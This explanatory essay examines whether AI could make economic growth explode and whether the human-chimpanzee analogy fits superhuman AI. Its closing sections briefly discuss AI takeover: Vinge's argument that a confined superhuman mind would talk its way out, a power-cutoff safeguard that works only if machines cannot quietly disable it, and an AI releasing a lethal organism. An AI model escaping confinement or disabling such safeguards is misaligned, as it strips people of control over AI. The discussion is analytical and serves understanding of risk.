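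Roodman's data begin in 10,000 BC, when four million people each lived on the equivalent of $400 a year, for a total output of $1.6 billion. To allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, he added random shocks at every moment, using mathematics that economists had developed for share prices. He then chose the values of the constants that made the actual record most probable, and simulated thousands of alternative histories. Growth exploded by 3000 BC in one of them and had still not exploded by AD 5000 in others.

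In Roodman's model, starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that output would never become infinite was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. He had hoped the shocks would make an explosion possible rather than almost certain. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, he treats the infinity as a sign that the model stops working at some point. Output could still become enormous, most plausibly because of AI, or it could collapse if growth used up natural resources.

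He also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to one date and predicting output at the next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also unusually high. All four figures since 1990 were low. If the model were correct, its errors would be random, so these runs of high and low figures suggest that the industrial revolution was a real break, as Hanson thought, and that something has since held growth back.

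On the smooth version of the curve, the growth rate equals 1/(B × years left before the curve reaches infinity). In 2019, with B at 0.55 and 28 years left, that was about 6.5% a year, far above the actual average of 3.7% since 2000.

A likely reason is that people stopped having larger families as they grew richer. For most of history, more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. A model in which output is the only variable can't represent this change.

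Roodman replies that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. In standard economic models, growth settles at a constant rate only because economists assume that technology improves at a constant rate. That is a good reason not to treat steady growth as a law. But American output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and the data for that period are far better than any we have for 10,000 BC.

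### How good are the ancient data?

In an influential 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer used historical population estimates to argue that growth rises with the size of the economy. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, checked the sources of those estimates and found that the ones from 10,000 BC to 400 BC seemed to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

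The book was probably Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), it was Kremer's main source, and the economic historian Angus Maddison also relied on it heavily for the period before 1500. De Long used it too. Data sets that agree about ancient growth may therefore be based on the same guesses.

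Everyone in this debate agrees that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but they disagree about whether it had already been speeding up for thousands of years. When Garfinkel fitted the kind of curve Kremer used to population data up to 1700, his estimate of B, which measures how strongly growth accelerates, came out somewhere between −0.2 and 0.5. That range is consistent with no acceleration.

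Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, showed in the comments that the evidence for accelerating growth depends heavily on the population in AD 1. If the population grew fivefold from then to 1700, the same rate would have multiplied it by 13,000 over the 10,000 years before AD 1. It probably grew less than a hundredfold in those years, so growth must have sped up. But if the population in AD 1 was larger than people think and only doubled by 1500, that slower rate would have produced about a hundredfold growth over the earlier 10,000 years, and most of the evidence of acceleration disappears.

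Christiano still preferred the continuous curve, because a model with three separate modes has more constants to adjust, which makes a good fit less impressive. He also thought such a model describes the centuries since 1500 badly. Garfinkel answered that foraging, farming and industrial societies grew in such different ways that a break between them is plausible. The arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas may have caused part of the population surge after 1500, and it looks more like a single lucky event than part of a trend.

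Roodman replied in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals one, even though any value above zero eventually leads to infinity. Garfinkel accepted this. Roodman conceded that growth may come in episodes, possibly all in the past, but pointed out that Hanson's episodes also lead to infinity. After a transition to doubling times of weeks, the next transition could follow within days and bring doubling times of seconds.

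As Karnofsky notes in *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, the modern phase is clearly much shorter and faster than the earlier ones, but that could reflect either continuous acceleration or a new mode of growth. Christiano's conclusion from the long record was only "maybe, maybe not". This evidence is enough to reject complete confidence that growth will stay near 3% a year, but not to predict when another leap might come.

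### From a curve to a mechanism

Davidson estimated the chance of AGI from decades of failed attempts to build it. In Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), he instead asked what had made growth accelerate and whether AI could make it accelerate again. More output had supported more people, whose ideas raised output further, but this loop ended when families became smaller. If AI could replace human workers, including researchers, output could pay for more computers instead, and the loop would start again.

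Roodman gives a simple example of how reinvesting output can speed up growth. An economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. There are now four units to invest instead of one, so each input rises from two to six. The inputs have tripled, so output rises 3 × 3 = 9-fold, to 36.

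This argument doesn't rely on estimates of ancient Rome's population, but it does assume that AI does nearly all the work and that nothing else runs short. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, objects that a small change in one assumption can reverse what such models predict. Suppose output is proportional to Kᵅ, where K counts machines and AI workers together. If α is slightly below one, doubling K less than doubles output, and growth eventually slows. If α is slightly above one, growth keeps accelerating and output heads toward infinity.

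If AI did all the work, building a second copy of every factory, computer and power station should roughly double output, which would put α close to the knife-edge value of one. New ideas would raise α, while limited land, energy and minerals would lower it. We can't tell from the model which effect would be larger, and history is little help because people have never been able to manufacture workers.

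Other economists expect the slowest tasks to limit growth. Suppose people spend equal time on ten essential tasks, and AI learns to do nine of them instantly and for free. Everyone can then work on the tenth, so output rises tenfold and stops there. If that rise took 20 years, output would grow about 12% a year, which is extraordinary but not explosive.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have built a model on this idea, using the history of automation in the United States to set its pace. Growth in the model accelerates so slowly that output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher in 2060. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) is even more pessimistic, and estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years, largely because Acemoglu expects companies to automate only about 5% of tasks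 in that time.

Both forecasts depend on how fast AI takes over tasks. Acemoglu relied on studies of 2023 chatbots, which could do far less than today's systems, so his 5% now looks much too low. Jones and Tonetti based their pace of automation on machines that each did a few jobs, so it may also be too slow for systems that can learn many. But their point about bottlenecks still holds as long as some essential tasks need people.

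World output would be a late indicator of a new growth mode, because in Hanson's models the new mode exists inside the old economy long before it affects the total. Christiano described how this might look with AI. If an automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it would be adding about five percentage points to yearly growth by the time it made up a tenth of the whole. At one doubling a year, it would grow from 1% to 10% of the economy in less than four years.

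Forecasters could watch how fast the automated sector grows and whether it slows down as it gets bigger. Most fast-growing sectors slow down because they come to depend on customers and suppliers in the rest of the economy. Computing power grew at a similar pace for decades without changing the growth rate of the world economy, since people still had to do most of the other work.

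## Will superhumans stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees?

If machines take over most of people's work, they may go on to exceed human ability. Many writers describe what would follow by saying that superhumans would be to us what we are to chimpanzees. This analogy uses the gap between two living species as a guide to the gap between people and something nobody has ever met.

### From Nietzsche's ape to the gorilla problem

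Friedrich Nietzsche used the comparison in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883). The prophet Zarathustra tells a crowd that man will seem as laughable and embarrassing to the superman as the ape seems to man. Nietzsche's superman is someone who creates new values, and Nietzsche mentioned the ape to shame the listeners, not to make a forecast.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years. He wrote that such a machine would not be our tool, any more than we are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He argued that animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by imagining the results of an action before trying it. Machines that could simulate results even faster would, in his view,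 differ from us as much as we differ from other animals.

In 2008 Yudkowsky complained that people picture intelligence as a scale running from the village idiot to Einstein. He thought the two would be at almost the same point on a scale that included mice and chimpanzees. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that our fate would come to depend on machines more intelligent than us, as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the name "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people can stay in control of their own future alongside much more intelligent machines.

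Some recent versions replace the chimpanzee with a chicken or an ant. In a 2025 interview, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that anyone who wants to know what life is like for a species that isn't the most intelligent should ask a chicken. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI, Conitzer imagines people trying to serve an ant colony.

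People who use the comparison usually make three claims at once: superhumans would be far more capable than we are, we could not understand them, and they would decide what happens to us. All three are true of humans and chimpanzees today, but each needs its own support because one can be true without the others. For example, a surgeon controls what happens to a patient under anesthetic, even if the patient could have learned to do the surgeon's work.

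### What separated humans from chimpanzees

The lines that led to humans and chimpanzees split six or seven million years ago. The most visible difference between the two species is in the brain. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has about 86 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 28 billion.

Neuron counts alone don't explain the gap. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, nearly all of them in a part of the brain that mainly coordinates movement. In the cortex, the outer layer that does much of the brain's planning and reasoning, humans have 16 billion and elephants under 6 billion, but one species of pilot whale has about 37 billion. Brain size alone also doesn't explain why people began farming only about 12,000 years ago, since human brains reached roughly their present size some 300,000 years ago.

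In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested how larger brains affect individuals' abilities before school and culture have had much effect. They gave the same tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution someone had just demonstrated.

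| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on physical tasks, and did worse at using a stick as a tool. The largest difference was in copying, where most children got everything right and most apes got nothing right. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from one another. However, the demonstrators were human, which probably helped the children. Many of the apes were also adults, so the tie on physical tasks doesn't mean that adult humans reason about objects only as well as chimpanzees do.

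Learning from others matters because it lets knowledge build up. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes European explorers who starved or fell ill in places where local people lived well. Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian desert in 1861 from eating a fern called nardoo. They had not prepared it by the Yandruwandha people's method, which removes a poison. One person could not easily have worked out this method alone. Generations had improved it and passed it on, and language made it much easier to teach.

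A simple model shows how much the quality of copying can matter. Suppose each generation invents one useful technique and passes on a fraction r of everything it knows. The number of techniques then settles at:

1/(1 − r)

If three species are equally inventive, one that passes on half of its techniques ends up with two, one that passes on 90% ends up with ten, and one that passes on 99% ends up with 100. In 2012 the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model.

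Today's gap is between a chimpanzee and a person who has inherited the work of billions of others. Biology made that inheritance possible, but it doesn't account for most of what the person can do. A commenter on the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* observes that someone raised by chimpanzees would have far less influence on the world despite having a human brain.

### A step from zero to one

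Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* argues that these causes make the comparison misleading. Humans have symbolic language and technology that improves from one generation to the next, while chimpanzees have neither. Gaining each was a step from zero to one that nobody can take again. For example, people can already predict the motion of the planets, so a greater mind could only make the predictions slightly better, a much smaller change than going from no physics to physics. Similarly, a greater mind could harvest more energy than the hundreds of quintillions of joules people already harvest each year, but it would not be starting from zero.

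Vinding also disputes the idea that all humans sit close together on the scale of ability, using chess ratings as a test. In the Elo system, the weaker player's expected share of the points depends on the rating difference D:

1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

A beginner at chess might have a rating of 300. The highest human rating ever reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and Vinding cites an estimate of about 3600 for perfect play. By these figures, the gap between a beginner and Carlsen is more than three times the gap between Carlsen and perfect play. Computers took about four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997.

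The estimate of perfect play now looks slightly too low. The program Stockfish is rated about 3650 on a widely used list of engine ratings, and higher on lists for faster games. These ratings are not exactly comparable with Carlsen's, because engines earn them by playing one another. But top engines draw so often from the normal starting position that organizers make them start from positions that favor one side. This suggests that the engines are close to perfect play, so Vinding's main point about chess still holds.

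A distance that looks short on the rating scale is less reassuring than it seems, because it is still enough for the human to lose almost every game. With a gap of 768 points, Carlsen could expect to score about 1.2%, or roughly one point in every 84 games.

Chess is also an unusually slow case. In the board game Go, programs went from professional level to beating everyone in about two years, and Yudkowsky conceded that even this was somewhat longer than he had expected (Ngo and Yudkowsky 2021). In mathematics, AI systems went from unreliable addition to famous proofs in about three years.

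Vinding is right that nobody can invent language twice, but that doesn't rule out another step that matters as much. Miles says in *We’re as Smart as the Universe Gets* that the biologist John Maynard Smith counted language as the last of eight major transitions in the history of life, after changes such as the origin of complex cells and sexual reproduction. The first seven couldn't happen twice in the same line of descent either, yet each was followed by another major transition. But the eight transitions took about four billion years, so the list gives no reason to expect a ninth soon.

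Miles himself thinks there will be no ninth for intelligence. He argues that natural selection stopped favoring cleverer brains once culture held large groups together, so evolved minds everywhere in the universe stop at about our level. Selection probably didn't stop so completely, and the argument wouldn't apply to minds that engineers design.

### Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet

François Chollet, who created a popular programming tool for neural networks, argued in 2017 that machines could not rapidly improve themselves far beyond us. Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He repeatedly asked why Chollet's arguments would not also rule out humans being much more capable than chimpanzees.

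| Chollet's argument | The same argument about chimpanzees |
|---|---|
| A mind depends on its body, surroundings and culture | So does a chimpanzee's, and humans still surpassed it |
| The cleverest people don't take over the world | The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but humans do |
| A brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them | A human brain could not work much better than a chimpanzee's |
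| People with very high IQs may be more prone to some mental illnesses | Very clever chimpanzees might be too, which would not make them the cleverest possible animals |

This is a sound use of a single past case, because Chollet's arguments rely on general claims about minds, and humans are a counterexample to those claims. But it doesn't show that a much greater mind is likely, or that anyone knows how to build one.

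Chollet's best argument was that human power comes from civilization, not from any individual brain, so one machine could not outdo all of us. Yudkowsky answered with examples from chess and Go. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go from only the rules, and in three days it surpassed what people had learned over many centuries.

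These examples show that a single mind can sometimes beat an accumulated culture. Go favors the machine, though, because a program can play millions of games against itself and find out at once who won. Drug developers have to wait for clinical trials to find out whether a drug works.

### Could another small change open a gap?

The human leap is remarkable partly because the biological change behind it seems modest. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and compares the leap to a nuclear chain reaction. Under the same physics, the reaction dies out if each neutron releases slightly fewer than one new neutron on average and grows exponentially if it releases slightly more.

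Culture could work the same way. Suppose that, in the model above, every 100 techniques a generation knows also lead to 5 new ones. A species that passes on 90% of its techniques still levels off at 20 techniques. One that passes on 96% adds more than it loses in every generation, so its knowledge grows without limit.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo accepted that our ancestors made something like a sudden leap in ability, but doubted that AI would. He told Yudkowsky in their 2021 conversation that the human leap came partly from a sudden shift to culture, and that AI systems would have culture from the start. He also expected people to do whatever the machines could not yet do, which would make any jump less abrupt. He thought our ancestors' progress would also have been more gradual if they had lived beside another intelligent species and learned from it.

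*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes a related argument from Paul Christiano. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology or do science, so simple changes might have made them much better at both. AI developers select for useful abilities all the time, so they are less likely to miss such easy improvements.

Yudkowsky replied that people expect the history of AI to be smooth only because they don't know it yet. Human history contained an odd threshold, and he expected the history of AI to contain some too. That may be right, but it is more a reason for uncertainty than for expecting a leap. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that nobody knows exactly what took humans over the threshold, so forecasters can't check whether the same cause is present in AI or say how close AI is to a similar threshold.

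Brain size is one possible cause of the leap from chimpanzees to humans, and AI models offer a rough test of it. The same website gives the number of adjustable connections in OpenAI's models, which rose from 1.5 billion in GPT-2 to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion in GPT-4 four years later. That is more than six triplings, compared with one from chimpanzee to human. If tripling the size were enough on its own, AI should have made six such leaps by 2023. It improved quickly, but mostly at a fairly steady pace. A connection in a model is not the same as a neuron, but this is some evidence that size was not the whole cause in humans either.

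### Speed, copying and memory

Superhumans might think as humans do, only much faster. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and distinguished it from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He doubted that speed alone was enough, and asked whether a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would arrive at a human insight.

Speeding up a dog's mind probably wouldn't give it human insight, but people, unlike dogs, build on what earlier generations discovered. Human brains hardly changed between 1517 and 2017, yet people went from sailing ships to spacecraft. A community of minds no better than ours could make similar progress in much less time if it ran fast enough.

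How much time faster thinking would save depends on what else slows research down. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress only 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for experiments to run. At that rate they would make 500 years of progress in ten years. If they had to wait so often that they were only five times faster, the same progress would take a century.

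Copying may matter even more. Training a human expert takes 20 or 30 years, and the expertise is mostly lost when the person dies. Developers can copy a trained AI system in minutes, and each copy starts with everything the original knew. In the model of culture, r is then 100%, since nothing gets lost between generations. Vinding would be right to call this an improvement on what people already do, but the number of techniques in the model rises ever more steeply as r approaches 100%, so the improvement could still make a huge difference.

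Yudkowsky also expected people to get more out of AI by running more of it, which they can't do with a brain. Ngo objected in 2021 that it was hard to make a neural network better by giving it more computing power while it worked on a problem. That has since changed, as reasoning models give better answers when they get more time, and developers run many copies of a system together.

The case that superhumans could be far more capable than humans is therefore fairly strong, but it rests mostly on facts about computers. The comparison with apes shows that a large gap in ability can exist and that a small biological change can start one. The reasons to expect another gap are that computers are fast and software can be copied, and neither advantage separates humans from chimpanzees.

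### No single scale

"Far abler" suggests that we can rank minds from lowest to highest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we can't. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them.

Herrmann's results show the problem on a small scale. If the social tasks get a share w of the total weight, the children's lead over the chimpanzees in percentage points is:

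w × (74 − 36) = 38w

The children's lead is 19 points when social tasks get half the weight, about 4 points when they get a tenth, and zero when they get none. The data don't show which weight is right.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make. A program might reliably recognize thousands of kinds of objects and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They warn against treating such a mistake as proof that the system is stupid, since people also fall for optical illusions, and against treating a high score on an IQ test as proof of general ability. They expect people to remain better at some things as long as AI systems work differently from brains.

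Recent AI systems show this unevenness. In results from September 2025, people read the time correctly from 89% of the clock faces in a test called ClockBench, while the best AI model managed 13%. Two months earlier, AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Newer models read clocks much better, so any particular weakness may be short-lived. But even in 2026, when AI settled famous conjectures, expert reviewers were rejecting research papers that AI agents had written.

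These findings count against any precise version of the analogy. We can't say that a system is as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance. A rougher version is still possible. If one mind does better than another at nearly every task that matters for some purpose, we can call it more capable for that purpose however we weight the tasks. Yudkowsky made a similar reply to Chollet's suggestion that humans and octopuses are each specialized in being what they are. He pointed out that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and said that anyone who objects to calling this a difference in intelligence can use another word.

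### Could we understand them?

Vinge thought that superhumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson objected in 1998 that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly and have sciences of the mind, including neuroscience, computer science and the study of animal behavior. Hanson saw no reason we couldn't learn whatever further concepts we needed. Vinge replied that his intuition still favored the view that superhumans would be unknowable, though he had come to find views like Hanson's more plausible.

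Vinding quotes a similar argument from the writer Ramez Naam, who considers one of the most extreme minds anyone has proposed, a computer built around a star to use all its energy. Physics limits how much it could compute, and the speed of light limits how quickly it could exchange messages with others like it. Game theory suggests that its different parts would compete for resources. Humans can work out this much about such a mind, but a chimpanzee can't form any comparable picture of a human parliament.

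In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" and argues that a person can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. He argues that other minds might be faster or remember more, but people could make up the difference with computers.

Even if humans could understand a computation in principle, working through it might take too long. An advanced AI chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Someone checking one operation a second by hand would need more than 30 million years to check a single second of its work. We can therefore understand each step and still be unable to follow the whole, unless someone finds a shorter explanation.

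Yudkowsky gives the example of showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from 1517, who would not recognize it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. But a good teacher could explain that relationship to this person in an afternoon, and could never explain it to a chimpanzee. So the example shows that we might fail to foresee what superhumans would do, but not that we would be unable to understand it afterwards.

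Chess offers a small test of whether people can learn from a superhuman system. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, for ideas that human players did not use. They showed examples to four top grandmasters, who then got better at finding the right moves in other positions based on the same ideas. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so it can't prove much, and chess is far simpler than the world. Still, these players learned ideas from a superhuman system, whereas no goldfish has learned ideas from us.

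Conitzer believes that humans may be unable to understand some ideas. In one of his stories, humans who feel satisfaction when they protect ants from anteaters start farming anteaters so that they can release them and then kill them. The ants cannot understand this even when they are its victims, because they have no concept of a farm. Conitzer accepts that he can't give a direct example of an idea that humans could never have, so his argument rests on the analogy. That makes the disanalogy Hanson identified especially damaging, because ants have no abstract language.

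Conitzer also offers quantum physics as possible evidence that we are near our limits, since a century of work has not given us a good intuitive picture of it. But physicists use the theory to make extremely accurate predictions and engineers use it to design computer chips, so we seem to understand it well enough for those purposes without such a picture.

The claim about understanding has the weakest support of the three. The best reason to believe a modest version of it is that superhumans might produce ideas faster than any human could learn them. People already produce more work than any one person can learn, and they cope by trusting specialists. With superhumans, they would have to trust the machines, or other machines that check them.

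### Would they decide our fate?

People could lose control to something they understand well. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 Spaniards captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, although he had an army of tens of thousands nearby. The Incas had the same kind of brain as the Spaniards and could have learned to ride horses or make steel, as others in the Americas soon did, but they had no time before the attack. Smallpox and civil war had also weakened their empire.

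Conitzer makes the same point about AI. A system might act faster or on a larger scale than people, or be better at engineering, while understanding much of the world less well. He imagines such a system suddenly releasing an organism that kills everyone, even though the system could not keep itself running for a year. It would not be superhuman in general, and the chimpanzee comparison would make people look for the wrong warning signs.

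The comparison also oversimplifies how intelligence turns into power. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls it a sample of one and considers other pairs of species. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees don't control the forests where both live. The post finds no general pattern of cleverer animals ruling less clever ones. Humans seem to have crossed some threshold, but it is an open question whether superhumans would cross another.

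A commenter on the post quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. This overstates the case, because long before farming, humans had spread from Africa to Australia and the Americas, and many large animals died out after they arrived. But Chapman is right that most of the growth in human power came later, without any matching change in the brain. If superhumans gained power in the same way, people would have some time to respond, though perhaps not much if the machines learned quickly.

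Another commenter points out that cleverness is not always an advantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can force a much cleverer opponent to swerve. People might be able to make similar commitments, such as setting up a system that automatically cuts the power to a data center under certain conditions. Such a commitment only works if the machines can't quietly disable the system first.

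Vinge thought that confining a superhuman machine would fail for a related reason. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Each second for a jailer would be more than 11 days for the prisoner, who over the years could surely find some helpful-sounding advice that led to an escape. But the prisoner in this story already wants to get out. Whether an AI would want to is a separate question, which Barnett raised when he asked why writers compare AI with chimpanzees and not with golden retrievers.

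Miles fears that AI will be too much like other animals. Of more than a billion species, he says, only ours escaped "a world without compassion", so machines modeled on biology are a billion times more likely to lack compassion than to have it. This misuses a base rate. The species are all related, so they are not independent cases, and hardly any of them had brains that could have supported compassion. None of them learned from human writing, as today's AI systems do. That training doesn't guarantee good intentions, but it takes AI out of Miles's reference class.

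Gorillas show that a species at the mercy of another can fare badly or well. People cleared much of the gorillas' forest for farms and hunted them for meat, mostly without wishing to harm the species. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, the population fell to about 250 in 1981, then rose to 604 by 2016 after governments and charities paid for guards and vets. The gorillas had no influence over either change.

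Russell's gorilla problem is therefore serious if machines become much better than people at the things that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and can act without our help. Neither condition requires a mind that we can't understand. The most important difference between the two cases is that gorillas did not design humans, whereas people choose how to train AI systems and which power stations, weapons and bank accounts to connect them to. Whether those choices can keep people in control depends on how well developers can tell what a system will do once nobody can stop it, which we can't learn by studying apes.
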